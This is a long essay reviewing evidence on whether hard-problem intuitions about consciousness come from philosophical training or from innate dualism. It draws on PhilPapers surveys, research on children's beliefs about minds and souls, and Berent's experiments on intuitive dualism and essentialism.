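In 2020, 62% of the professional philosophers who answered the question accepted that there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30% denied it, according to *Survey Results*, published by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Among the members of the public in Díaz's last survey, 41% leaned towards a problem intuition about pain. The two questions are too different for these figures to be compared directly. But philosophers also differed from other people about whether a robot sees red, so it is reasonable to ask whether their training changed how they think about experience.

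Edouard Machery, who ran the robot experiments with Sytsma, thinks academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness that gives rise to the intuitions. He argues this in the Mind Chat podcast episode *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?* Nobody appears to have tested directly whether studying philosophy produces the intuitions, by asking the same students about the hard problem before and after a philosophy course. The evidence is indirect, and much of it fits other explanations.

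### How philosophers could come to differ from other people

Philosophy courses could create the intuition in students who had nothing like it, or sharpen a vague puzzlement that other students already felt. They might also leave people's intuitions unchanged. People who already find consciousness puzzling may be more likely to choose philosophy, or courses may only supply words, such as "qualia" and "explanatory gap", for something most people feel but few can express. These explanations predict different results.

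| Explanation | New philosophy students, compared with other new students | The same students after a course | Non-philosophers who answer plainly worded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training creates the intuition | No more puzzled | Much more puzzled | Mostly not puzzled |
| Training sharpens it | No more puzzled | More definite and consistent | Vaguely puzzled and easily swayed |
| Puzzled people choose philosophy | More puzzled | About the same | Less often puzzled than philosophers |
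| Training supplies a vocabulary | No more puzzled | Equally puzzled, but in technical terms | About as puzzled as philosophers |

A university could test these predictions by questioning new students before their first lecture, randomly assigning some to a course on consciousness and the rest to a course on something else, and questioning everyone again at the end. The study would need several lecturers, because a lecturer who thinks phenomenal consciousness is an illusion might talk students out of the intuition.

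Even this study might not show whether a course had created an intuition or brought out one that students already had. In the comments on *Regular people*, one reader argues that people's unprepared answers to a survey matter less than whether they find cases like Mary and zombies convincing. The blog's author replies that people who become convinced may have gained an insight or may just have picked up a meme. Researchers could test this by teaching another group an equally polished argument for a different gap, such as one between chemistry and life. If students accepted both arguments equally readily, the teaching would probably explain most of their agreement. If only the argument about consciousness persuaded them, they probably had some inclination to accept it already.

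### What philosophers say in surveys

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* give the answers of 931 philosophers from leading departments in 2009. 16% said zombies are inconceivable, 36% said they are conceivable but not possible, 23% said they are possible, and 25% gave other answers. A footnote in Chalmers's 2018 article mistakenly gives 23% as the share who judged zombies *impossible*. In 2020, a larger and more international group of philosophers gave similar answers.

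The PhilPapers survey first included a question about the hard problem in 2020. Of the philosophers who saw it, 55% accepted that there is a hard problem, 26% denied it, and about one in eight skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it. Many had volunteered to answer extra questions, so people interested in consciousness could have distorted the result. However, the figures were similar (56% and 23%) among those who got the question as part of their compulsory set.

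These answers are mostly considered judgments rather than immediate intuitions, as Chalmers says of the 2009 survey. A philosopher who answers that zombies are inconceivable after twenty years of criticising the zombie argument may have found them conceivable as a student.

Philosophers can also accept the hard problem without rejecting physicalism. In the same survey, 62% accepted that there is a hard problem and 52% endorsed physicalism, so at least 14%, or about one in seven, must hold both views. Some of them may mean only that consciousness is very hard to explain.

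### Do the most highly trained philosophers have the strongest intuitions?

If studying the arguments creates problem intuitions, we might expect philosophers of mind to have them more often than other philosophers, since they know the arguments best. The 2020 survey points slightly the other way. Leaving aside "other" answers, 27% of specialists in philosophy of mind said zombies are inconceivable, compared with 20% of other philosophers. The specialists were also somewhat more likely to be physicalists (67% against 61%). Philosophers of cognitive science were less likely than others to accept that there is a hard problem, though the correlation was weak (−0.17).

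This counts against the simplest version of the training hypothesis, that more training always means more puzzlement. But an introductory course could still create the intuition and later study supply reasons to resist it, since specialists have read the replies to the zombie argument as well as the argument itself.

People also choose their specialism partly because of what they already believe. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and studying the subject probably didn't convert most of them. Philosophers of religion were also slightly more likely than other philosophers to accept that there is a hard problem (a correlation of 0.14).

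The closest evidence to a longitudinal study comes from the philosophers who answered both surveys. Between 2009 and 2020, the share of this group who thought zombies possible rose from 20% to 22%, and the share who thought them inconceivable fell from 19% to 16%. These net changes are small, but more people could have changed their minds if similar numbers moved in opposite directions. Still, if philosophical training has a large effect on people's views about zombies, most of that effect probably occurs before they become professional philosophers.

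Researchers should therefore study students. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that the 2009 survey also collected answers from 829 graduate students and 217 undergraduates. Comparing them with professional philosophers would still not separate the effects of training from those of selection. Suppose that 50 of 100 undergraduates find consciousness puzzling. If 40 of those 50 go on to graduate school but only 10 of the others do, 80% of the graduate students will be puzzled, even though nobody has changed their mind.

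NEH Summer Institute's *Philosophy by Democracy* is an extreme example of the same difficulty. At the end of an institute on consciousness and intentionality, 28 people, including Chalmers, completed a poll. Of the 27 who answered a question about whether there is a deep explanatory gap between physical processes and consciousness, only one denied it. These people had chosen to spend part of their summer on the subject and had then discussed it with one another, so either selection or training could explain the result. A poll on the first day would have helped to separate the two.

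Of the 25 people in the same group who answered, 21 also said there is a deep explanatory gap between physical processes and intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be *about* things. Chalmers would not expect much puzzlement here, because he thinks beliefs raise no problem as acute as the one experiences raise. Perhaps people who spend enough time on the philosophy of mind come to see gaps in more places, or those who already see many gaps are drawn to such institutes.

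### What teachers report

Philosophy teachers disagree about how much persuasion their students need. Frankish and Carruthers reportedly often have to convince theirs that there is a hard problem. But a comment on *Regular people* quotes Chalmers as writing that, in informal surveys, a large majority of people said that something more than functions needs explaining, "even at Tufts". Dennett, perhaps the best-known critic of the hard problem, taught at Tufts for decades.

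These reports may be compatible. People can easily agree that an account of what the brain does leaves something out, especially when the person asking suggests it. Accepting that no physical account could ever fill the gap is harder, and students may resist that claim even if they feel some puzzlement. The audiences may also have differed, since people who come to hear Chalmers speak often come because they are interested in consciousness.

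None of these teachers is neutral, since Frankish and Carruthers reject the hard problem and Chalmers named it. Philosophers are also not very good at judging what other philosophers think. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results of the 2009 survey, their average estimates were off by 20 percentage points or more on many questions, and they underestimated how many philosophers reject physicalism. Their impressions of what students think before taking a course may be no more accurate.

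The surveys of the public suggest that training sharpens intuitions more often than it creates them. Most people already share the intuition about Mary without studying philosophy. A single paragraph changed many of Díaz's participants' answers about pain, so a term of lectures might turn a weak inclination into a firm opinion. The intuition about zombies is the best candidate for one that training creates, because few of Fischer and Sytsma's participants had it when the story used a neutral word.

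### Students and personality

To measure the effect of a course, researchers need to know what students thought before they took it. In *Assumptions about human nature*, Fahrenberg and Cheetham (2007) recruited first-term psychology students in Germany partly because their studies had hardly influenced them yet. The questionnaire covered God, the meaning of life and the paranormal as well as mind and body. The researchers also wanted to include students from later terms and other subjects, but expected them to be harder to sample.

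In earlier German research, 209 students of various subjects and 233 first-year psychology students considered ten positions on mind and body. Identity theory, which says that mental states are brain states, and interactionism, a form of dualism, were among the most popular. Students favour these opposing views without having studied much philosophy. But the views are about what the mind is, so they are a poor baseline for intuitions about the hard problem. Comparing first-term students with different students in later terms also could not rule out selection as the cause of any difference.

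Selection would be more plausible if researchers knew of a lasting trait that draws people both to philosophy and to the hard problem. David Yaden and Derek Anderson gave the 2009 PhilPapers questions to 314 professional philosophers and looked for links between their traits and their views. They found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views, although philosophers with more interest in numbers were more likely to be physicalists. Because everyone in the study was a philosopher, it could not show what leads people into philosophy.

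Training does not determine what a philosopher believes. Havlík et al. (2018) observe in *Personality Features and Mind-Body Problem* that two equally well-educated philosophers commonly hold completely different beliefs about the mind. Influences outside a person's own education may matter too. Hakwan Lau and Matthias Michel, for example, use the recent history of consciousness research to explain why the hard problem became popular.

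### Are trained intuitions better?

Even if philosophers acquire their intuitions through training, those intuitions may still be correct. A radiologist can see a tumour where other people see a grey smudge, and we trust her judgment because of her training. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, have defended the use of thought experiments with a similar argument, known as the expertise defence, that philosophers learn to judge them more carefully than other people do.

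The defence has some force in the case of zombies, because participants in several of the experiments may have misunderstood what they were supposed to imagine. Philosophers are more likely to answer the question the researcher meant to ask.

However, someone can understand a question and still answer it wrongly. Radiologists can improve because they learn from biopsies whether they were right. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010 that philosophers rarely get such clear feedback on their intuitions. If a philosopher judges that zombies are conceivable, a colleague may try to show that the idea contains a contradiction, but there is no test like a biopsy to check the judgment.

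In a 2015 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman looked for signs of expertise in philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. The order and wording of such cases influenced philosophers as much as other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less influenced, and encouraging people to reflect before answering did not reduce this influence.

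The 2020 PhilPapers survey confirmed that order matters in this case. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84% of those who had not yet seen the footbridge question would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who had seen it first.

A defender of expertise can reply that these are moral dilemmas, and that philosophers may be steadier about consciousness. The same survey gives this reply some support, since philosophers' answers about the hard problem and physicalism did not detectably depend on which question came first. But people who settled on a position years ago will usually repeat it whatever order the questions come in, whether or not their original intuition was reliable. Unfamiliar thought experiments about consciousness would be a better test. The closest evidence is Fischer's work on misleading words, in which philosophers too drew conclusions that the context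 had ruled out.

Disagreement among experts is another reason for doubt, though philosophers disagree less about whether zombies are conceivable than about whether they are possible. Of the 697 philosophers who chose one of the three main answers in 2009, 79% thought zombies conceivable. Within that group, 60% thought zombies impossible and 40% thought them possible. The agreement on conceivability would be better evidence of expertise if philosophers had reached it independently, but many probably first read about zombies in the work of philosophers who were arguing that zombies are conceivable.

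## Are children natural dualists?

If hard-problem intuitions are innate, children should show signs of them long before they could study philosophy. Psychologists have studied children's ideas about the mind for decades, but Chalmers notes that perhaps the largest body of this research is about belief, such as whether a three-year-old understands that someone can believe something false. The closest evidence on the hard problem comes from research on intuitive dualism. By the age of five or six, many children say that a dead mouse still has thoughts, and that copying a hamster's body doesn't copy all its memories. It is much less clear that children are born thinking this way, or that these answers show that they find experience hard to explain.

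### One system for objects and another for minds

The psychologist Paul Bloom (2004), in *Natural-Born Dualists*, argues that children are dualists from the start. On his account, babies have two separate systems for making sense of the world, one of which deals with physical objects. Babies are surprised if an experimenter takes away a table and the toy on it stays in mid-air, held by a hidden wire. They also expect objects to be solid and to go on existing behind a screen.

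The other system deals with people. Babies prefer faces to almost anything else, and before their first birthday they expect people to pursue goals. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. They then expected it to reach for the same toy even when the toy was in a new place, but they did not expect this of a rod that moved the same way.

Bloom thinks dualism is a by-product of this arrangement. Because the two systems are distinct, children come to see a person as two things, a body and a soul that occupies it. He thinks they are mistaken, and says there is no doubt that mental life comes from the brain. Berent's explanation of why zombies seem conceivable builds on the same hypothesis.

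Having separate systems for understanding bodies and minds isn't enough to make someone a dualist, as Bloom acknowledges. People recognise faces and voices in different ways, but they don't conclude that a friend's face and voice belong to two different beings. Babies could likewise understand bodies and minds without thinking of them as separable.

"Dualist" can also mean something quite weak. In *Therefore I Am* (2004), a chapter of his book *Descartes' Baby*, Bloom describes experiments in which Henry Wellman told young children about one boy who had a cookie and another who was thinking about a cookie. Even three-year-olds understood that other people could see and touch the first cookie but not the second. Wellman called young children dualists because they know that thoughts are a different kind of thing from physical objects. But physicalists also distinguish having a cookie from thinking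 about one. To show that children are dualists in a stronger sense, researchers need evidence that children think a mind could exist without its body.

### Do babies think people are solid?

Bloom went further and called babies "super-dualists". He suggested that they see people as entirely immaterial, and so do not expect them to obey physical constraints such as solidity and gravity. His evidence was an experiment that he ran with two colleagues, Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004), in *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?*

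They used a method that Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) had tried with objects. An object slides behind one screen, and then what looks like the same object comes out from behind a second screen, though nothing has crossed the gap between them. A single object could not do this, so there must be two. Infants who have seen this later look longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, apparently because one is more surprising. Infants who saw the object cross the gap look longer at two.

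Kuhlmeier and her colleagues found this pattern in five-month-olds who watched blocks. But when infants watched a video of a person walking, they looked equally long at one person and at two, whether or not the person had crossed the gap. The researchers concluded that infants of this age do not readily see humans as material objects.

The conclusion depends on infants failing to show a preference, which can happen for many reasons. The researchers acknowledged this problem in their discussion (reposted by the blog Odd Science in 2006), and Rakison and Cicchino's reply, *Is an infant a people person?*, also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data. Earlier work with objects gives another reason for caution. In two experiments by Spelke and her colleagues, an object was hidden behind a single wide screen for a time that either did or did not fit its speed, and infants gave no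 sign of using the timing to work out how many objects there were. That result hardly shows that infants think objects are immaterial, so failing to use one clue to count people doesn't show that they think people are immaterial.

In *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006) ran a more direct test with 34 infants. Eighteen watched a toy train move along a track and pass behind a small panel, and sixteen watched a human hand do the same. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a wall behind the panel. A short wall stopped before the track, so the train or hand could pass in front of it. A long wall blocked the track, so the train or hand seemed to go through it. The infants' average looking times for the two events were as follows.

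| | Seems to pass through the wall | Passes in front of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Toy train | 12.3 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Human hand | 11.7 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

Infants looked longer at the impossible event with both the hand and the train, and 13 of the 16 who watched the hand showed this pattern. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of a few seconds between the effects for hands and trains. But if babies thought that people were immaterial, a hand passing through a wall should not have surprised them at all.

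Saxe and colleagues suggest that the infants in the earlier study assumed the person had gone round the back. Babies often see people leave by one door and return by another, but they never see anyone walk through a wall. One study showed a whole person and the other only a hand and arm, but this difference seems unlikely to matter, since most of the evidence that infants see people as having goals also comes from showing them hands and arms.

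Saxe and colleagues add that infants and adults may easily see that people are both agents and material objects, and struggle only to understand *how* they can be both. That struggle would be closer to the hard problem than super-dualism is, though someone could be as puzzled about how matter can have goals as about how it can have feelings.

### What do children think the brain does?

Bloom's other evidence comes from older children. Five-year-olds know that people can't think without a brain, but they usually don't realise that hopping, brushing your teeth or pretending to be a kangaroo takes a brain too. Bloom's six-year-old son Max told him that his brain did the seeing, hearing and thinking, but that Max himself, perhaps with some help from his brain, dreamed, felt sad and loved his brother. Bloom concludes that children see the brain as a "cognitive prosthesis", which the soul uses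 much as a person uses a calculator.

Max's view of sadness comes close to a metaphysical problem intuition. But children don't deny the brain a role in all experiences, or only in experiences. Max thought that his brain did the tasting, although tasting a lemon is an experience. And five-year-olds don't think hopping needs a brain, although they presumably don't think hopping is non-physical. A simpler explanation is that adults tell children the brain is for thinking, and children take this to mean thinking hard. Children of this age also say that they can go for long periods without thinking.

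Researchers also told children a story in which surgeons move a child's brain into a pig's head. The children said the pig would be as smart as a person but would keep the pig's memories, personality and identity. They may have thought that the pig's soul stayed in its body, or they may have judged identity by the body, since the rest of it was still the pig's. Some children also say that a heart transplant could pass on a trait such as kindness, which would be surprising if they thought kindness belonged to an immaterial soul.

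### What does a dead mouse still want?

The best-known evidence for dualism in children is a 2004 study by Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund. They told children a story in which an alligator eats a mouse, then asked what the mouse could still do. Most four- to six-year-olds understood that the mouse would never need to go to the bathroom again and that its ears and brain no longer worked. But according to *Therefore I Am*, over half of them said that its mental life continued. They said, for example, that it was still hungry, was still thinking about the alligator, or still wanted to go home.

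The youngest children did not distinguish much between kinds of mental state, and were about as likely to say that hunger continues after death as that thoughts do. Older children and adults were more likely to say that knowledge, emotions and desires continue than that hunger and the senses do. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues found the same relative difference across six populations, although most answers were not dualist.

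This pattern makes it hard to connect the study with the hard problem. Hunger and hearing are good examples of phenomenal consciousness, whereas knowing something often doesn't feel like anything. If people thought of experience as the part of the mind that can separate from the body, they should be at least as likely to say that hunger survives death as that knowledge does.

Nichols (2006), in *Do children think of the self as the soul?*, takes the results to be about identity and to show that children don't think a self needs the same body to continue. It is also unclear how literally children mean their answers. By age four, children know that death stops animals and people from acting, as Barrett and Behne (2005) found with German children and Shuar children from Ecuador. So a child who says that the dead mouse wants to go home probably doesn't expect it to set off. Some children may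 have meant only that the mouse was the kind who loved its mother, as an adult might say of a dead friend.

Even a child who sincerely believes that the mouse's mind survives need not find experience hard to explain. The child may think that living mice feel hungry because their stomachs are empty, and see nothing more to explain. An adult can also be baffled by how brain cells produce pain and still be certain that pain stops when the brain does. Bloom similarly points out that a dualist can believe the soul dies with the body, and that a physicalist can believe in an afterlife, perhaps because God will rebuild the body and brain.

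### Copying a hamster

Researchers can test whether children separate mind from body without mentioning death by asking them about a duplicate. Bruce Hood explains in HuffPost that young children are not very good at answering thought experiments, so he and his colleagues based a demonstration on *The Prestige*, a film in which a machine appears to copy people. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, 2012) reports five studies in which five- and six-year-olds saw a machine apparently copy a live hamster.

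The children thought the second hamster shared more of the original's physical properties than its memories of particular events. They may have thought no machine could copy a record of the past. To test this, another study compared the hamster with a digital camera. The children thought the hamster's memories were less likely to be copied than the camera's record of events. They expected even fewer of the memories to be copied when the original hamster had a name.

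Hood and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with young children thinking that some mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Another explanation is based on what "remember" means. We normally say that people remember an event only if it happened to them. The second hamster has only just come out of the machine, so in this sense it can't remember meeting the child earlier, however closely its brain matches the original's. But a copy of a photograph still shows the party, even though the copy wasn't there. This explanation would also account for why the name mattered, since a name draws attention to which hamster is which.

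The task also provides little evidence about children's views on experience. A child could deny that the new hamster remembers her and still be sure that it would enjoy being stroked. In the zombie experiments, by contrast, Fischer and Sytsma asked adults whether a physical copy would have any experiences at all. To test children for anything like the zombie intuition, researchers would need to ask whether the new hamster can feel.

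### Is the soul the same thing as the mind?

Bloom often uses "soul" and "mind" for the same thing, but children who have heard about souls distinguish the two. Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris asked children aged 4 to 12 whether a religious ritual affects the mind, the brain or the soul. Most said that baptism changes only the soul. In a second study, children aged 6 to 12 distinguished the soul from the mind and brain by what it does and how stable it is. They thought the soul, unlike the mind and the brain, was not important for thinking or for keeping the body going.

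A child like this may believe that her soul will go to heaven without having a view on whether her brain produces her toothache. If the soul plays no part in everyday mental life, it can't be what feels the toothache. The children must also have learned some of this from adults, since no child could work out alone what baptism is supposed to do.

Hodge (2008), in *Descartes' Mistake*, uses similar evidence to argue that people are not intuitive Cartesian dualists. Descartes thought that the mind is a different substance from the body, takes up no space, and is what makes someone the person they are. If people naturally thought this way, they should imagine the dead as minds without bodies, but Hodge argues that myths, funeral rites and religious art don't fit this expectation. In *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents*, a later post on the website Cognition and Culture, he says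 he pictures his dead relatives hugging each other when a new one arrives, so he imagines them with arms. He also says he can't picture the Hindu god Ganesh without his elephant's head.

Bloom's own chapter contains examples that support Hodge. Early Christians insisted that Jesus rose with his actual body, that he ate food and that his disciples could touch him. And people who believe a soul has left for heaven still visit the grave.

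*Are humans intuitive dualists?*, another contributor's introduction to the debate on the same website, gives two reasons to doubt that ideas about the afterlife are as strong evidence as Hodge supposes. First, people may picture the dead with bodies because it is hard to picture someone without one. Second, a man who imagines his grandmother hugging her sister in heaven knows that the body he buried is still in the ground, so he must think that she can exist without *that* body, even if she needs some sort of body.

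Hodge's evidence therefore counts more against Descartes's view of the mind than against the idea that a person can leave their body behind. He does not deny that people can think in dualist terms. In his reply to critics, he says his most pressing objection is the evidence that people, at least in the West, do not think of the soul as the mind. In Western belief the soul survives death, so we may learn very little from surveys about the afterlife about what people think the mind is.

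### Are children born dualists or do they learn it?

Bloom argues against the idea that children learn dualism from stories, films and religious teaching, though he calls it perfectly plausible. But his two main examples, the limits of the brain and the dead mouse, both come from children of four or older, who have been listening to adults for years. His experiment with five-month-olds was the only one that could have shown dualism before language, and Saxe and colleagues' result makes it hard to rely on.

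Adults talk to children in ways that could teach them dualism. Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005) found that adults refer to the mind more than the brain when they talk about deciding, remembering, thinking and dreaming, and that children's own speech has the same bias. This may be how children like Max come to think that the brain doesn't do the dreaming. Or adults and children may talk alike because they were all dualists to begin with. Bloom points to phrases such as "my brain" and "my body", which make the brain and body sound like possessions. But people also say "my mind" and "my soul", so such phrases can't show that people think of themselves as souls.

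Bering has argued that the age differences are evidence against children learning the idea of an afterlife from adults. If they did, older children should believe in it more, yet the youngest children were the most likely to say that the mouse's mental life continued. However, the youngest children also understood death least well, and were more likely than older ones to say that some of the mouse's bodily functions continued. They may have been describing the mouse as they would a living one. Bloom himself notes that adults often tell children that a dead grandmother is asleep or has gone away, and sleeping or absent people still have minds.

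Researchers still disagree about whether children need to be taught that a mind can exist without a body. Natalie Emmons and Deborah Kelemen think children come to believe this spontaneously, according to Parenting Science's *Do children believe in souls?*. Harris puts more weight on testimony, meaning what other people tell us. His 2025 publication list includes a recent paper titled "Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony". The two views can be combined, because children may find it easy to think of a person apart from their body but need adults to tell them about heaven.

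Psychologists could also ask children about experience more directly. Reuter searched a large database of children's conversations and found only one use of words like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. But children used "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, so they do have words for particular experiences. A five-year-old could probably follow a version of Mary's story about a girl who has read every book about lemons but never tasted one. Researchers could ask the child whether the girl would learn anything from her first bite, and whether a very clever doctor who looked inside her brain could work out what the lemon tasted like to her.

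## Does intuitive dualism make consciousness seem hard to explain?

In *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Iris Berent argues that the hard problem comes partly from two biases. One is intuitive dualism, which she traces, as Bloom does, to our separate ways of understanding objects and people. The other is essentialism, the belief that a living thing has an innate essence hidden inside its body. Essentialism is why people think a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. There is fairly good evidence that many adults have dualist leanings, even if they say they are physicalists, but much less evidence that these leanings make experience seem hard to explain.

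### Copying a hamster, a scientist and a robot

For *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists* (2015), Forstmann and Burgmer turned Hood's hamster experiment into a written story for adults. A machine scans a hamster called Jimmy and builds a "100% identical" copy, molecule by molecule. Participants learned six physical facts about Jimmy, such as that he had a limp, and six mental ones, such as that he was afraid of a cruel intern. They then rated how far each fact applied to Jimmy and to the copy, on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". In later studies, the machine copied a hamster without a name, a human scientist or a robot. The average ratings for the copies were as follows:

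| What the machine copied | Physical facts | Mental facts (for the robot, computational) |
|---|---|---|
| Named hamster (98 people) | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Unnamed hamster (58 people) | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Human scientist (67 people) | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Robot (55 people) | 5.93 | 5.94 |

The robot's ratings suggest that people weren't simply doubting the machine. The scientist's ratings are harder to interpret, because participants thought that even the original scientist lost some of his mental characteristics. An average near 4 means that participants as a group were undecided about whether the copy had Jimmy's mind.

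Forstmann and Burgmer also tested whether dualism is people's first reaction. They asked 73 people to remember a code while judging the hamster. The gap between physical and mental ratings for the copy was 1.77 points among those with a difficult code ("n63#m1Q") and 0.90 among those with an easy one ("1234567"). The gap was also larger when German students first wrote about a time their intuition had served them well, rather than a time careful reasoning had. In the larger of two studies, with 108 students, it was 3.39 points for those who wrote about intuition and 2.50 for those who wrote about reasoning.

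The writing task did not change how much these students agreed with dualism when asked directly, and their direct answers correlated only weakly with their judgments about the hamster (0.17 and 0.22 on two measures). A person who says in a survey that the mind is the brain may therefore have a different first reaction. Anyone who believes in hidden intuitions needs separate evidence of this kind, although these results concern dualism rather than the hard problem.

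In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) looked for dualism with a task that leaves even less time to think. Participants sorted words as quickly as they could under pairs of labels. In the first experiment, 32 students were faster and more accurate when "body" was paired with "object" than with "stuff", but the second label made no difference for "mind". In later experiments, people sorted words under "mind" more readily when it was paired with "airy" than with "solid", even if they explicitly rejected dualism. But a physicalist can also find "airy" a better match for thoughts, because a process can be part of the body without being a solid object, as digestion is.

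As in Hood's study of children, the hamster results may depend partly on what "remember" means, since the copy has never met the sister Jimmy remembers. In the last study, a machine destroyed Jimmy and rebuilt him somewhere else. The gap between physical and mental ratings was 0.85 points when the machine used new molecules and 0.37 when it used his original ones. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people are "essentialistic dualists", who think of the mind as an essence attached to particular matter. However, people may think that a hamster rebuilt from the same molecules is the same hamster, and so has met his sister. Like Hood, Forstmann and Burgmer did not ask whether the copy would have experiences of its own.

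### Does mind-reading make people dualists?

Berent and Sansiveri describe how dualism could develop from watching people act. We expect an object to stay still until something touches it, but a hand reaches for a cup of coffee without anything pushing it. We explain the movement by the person's desire for coffee. Since desires don't seem to move things the way objects do, we come to think of them as non-physical.

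If this is right, people who are worse at working out what others think and want should be less dualist. Berent told Nautilus that this idea led her to study autistic people, who research suggests rely less on intuition and more on reasoning to understand other minds. She and two colleagues ran four experiments in 2022, which Neuroscience News' *The Idea That Mind and Body Are Separate Is Natural* summarises. Autistic participants were more likely than others to say that a replica of someone's body would have that person's thoughts. Unlike autistic participants, non-autistic participants thought that thoughts would persist in the afterlife. Autistic participants were also more inclined to see psychological traits as innate, as Berent expects of people who see the mind as part of the body. In the fourth experiment, non-autistic people who found it harder to work out what others think and want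 leaned more towards physicalism.

In *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* (2023), Berent found a similar difference between men and women. Men scored lower on mind-reading and were more likely to think that a replica would share a person's psychological traits. This fits the Liège survey, in which men were more likely than women to agree that the mind is fundamentally physical.

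These results are some of the best support for the hypothesis that dualism is innate, because Berent derived the prediction from a theory about how dualism arises. But they don't show that mind-reading causes dualism. Autistic and non-autistic people differ in other ways, some of which could affect how they answer questions about an afterlife. The link within the non-autistic group reduces this worry, but it is only a correlation. The experiments also don't show that autistic people find experience easier to explain. A more direct test would ask both groups Díaz's questions about pain.

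### Why does seeing red seem to change Mary?

Berent thinks Mary's first sight of red impresses us because it seems *more* physical than what she had before, whereas many philosophers think it impresses us because it gives her something beyond the physical facts. On Berent's account, we judge a change important if it affects a person's essence, which we think of as being in the body. Seeing seems bodily, since we do it with our eyes, whereas knowledge seems ethereal. Seeing a red rose therefore seems to affect Mary's essence, but her years of study don't.

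Berent tested this with workers on Prolific, another website that pays people to take part in studies. They rated from 1 to 7 how "transformative" an experience would be and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. In the first experiment, they compared Mary with Jack, a billiards champion with a perfect feel for how balls move, who takes a crash course in physics. In the second, one group read about Mary and another about Susan, an artist with a superb feel for colour who learns the science behind it. In the third and fourth, which were only about Mary, a scientist either showed her a red rose clearly or flashed it too briefly for her to notice.

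In all four experiments, participants thought that consciously seeing red would be transformative and would show up in Mary's brain. They did not think that Jack's or Susan's new knowledge or the unnoticed rose would be transformative. Berent also checked whether people who found an experience more transformative thought it more likely to show up in the brain.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correlation when Mary consciously sees red | Correlation in the comparison case |
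|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and Jack | 25 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Mary and Susan | 57 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| Clear and unnoticed rose | 29 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Clear and unnoticed rose, repeated | 56 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The correlation of 0.36 could be due to chance, but the other three correlations for Mary are statistically significant. Berent argues that the correlations should be negative or close to zero if people found Mary's experience important because it seemed non-physical.

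However, Chalmers could give the same answers as Berent's participants. He thinks experience is not physical but that the laws of nature tie it closely to the brain, so he would expect Mary's brain scan to change when she sees red. The results are evidence only against the idea that people imagine experience as leaving no trace in the brain. Berent acknowledges that she had to add assumptions to Chalmers's view to predict what people would say.

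A reviewer suggested that seeing colour for the first time may simply seem a bigger or more emotional change than learning some physics. Berent replied that the rose experiments did not compare seeing with knowing. But a clear view of a rose is also a bigger event than a flash that Mary doesn't notice, so people may reasonably expect it to leave a bigger trace.

The role of the two biases is less certain still. Berent says her results do not specifically show that essentialism produces the sense of transformation. To look for dualism, she asked the 56 people in the fourth experiment whether various traits would appear in a replica of someone's body or in the afterlife. People who expected more traits other than thoughts and knowledge to appear in the replica tended to find Mary's experience more transformative (a correlation of 0.32). Their answers about thoughts and knowledge did not significantly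 predict this, either for the replica (0.18) or for the afterlife (0.16). In her 2024 commentary, Berent describes this as a link between stronger dualist intuitions and stronger reactions to Mary. But the people who reacted more strongly tended to think more of the mind came with the body, as a physicalist would.

### If thoughts seem less physical, why do sensations seem harder to explain?

Berent's theory faces a more basic difficulty. In her experiments, people separate thoughts from the body more readily than they separate sensations from it. *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* reports a similar pattern, in which participants thought a copied body was less likely to keep a person's thoughts than their emotions and actions. But philosophers usually say sensations pose the hard problem and beliefs are easier to explain. If dualism were the source of the problem,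 we would expect people to be more puzzled by how a brain could know that Paris is in France than by how it could feel a toothache.

Berent answers that dualism is a "soft" constraint whose effect depends on what people are comparing. The zombie case contrasts consciousness with the body, and anything mental, including pain, seems ethereal compared with an arm or a leg. In Mary's case, the contrast is between seeing and knowing, which makes seeing seem bodily. In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent similarly argues that essentialism can outrank dualism when people think about traits they easily link to the body, such as seeing, walking and anger. She adds that this explains why philosophers' favourite examples of consciousness are perceptions, since those are the experiences that seem transformative.

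This may explain why seeing red seems important, but not why it seems hard to explain. If seeing red seems more bodily than knowledge does, a physical explanation of it should seem easier to find. Starting a new sport could transform someone's body without making anyone doubt that muscles are physical. Berent also says that Mary gains an experience rather than new knowledge, but the argument against physicalism depends on her learning something. Berent's question about transformation doesn't test whether people think Mary learns something. Gregory and colleagues asked about knowledge directly.

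Her answer also makes the theory harder to refute, because dualism can explain the intuition if a sensation seems non-physical, and essentialism can if it seems physical. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which bias would be stronger in a given case. For example, Berent's view suggests that people should find it easier to imagine a physical duplicate without beliefs than one without pain, while many philosophers would expect the opposite. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both cases.

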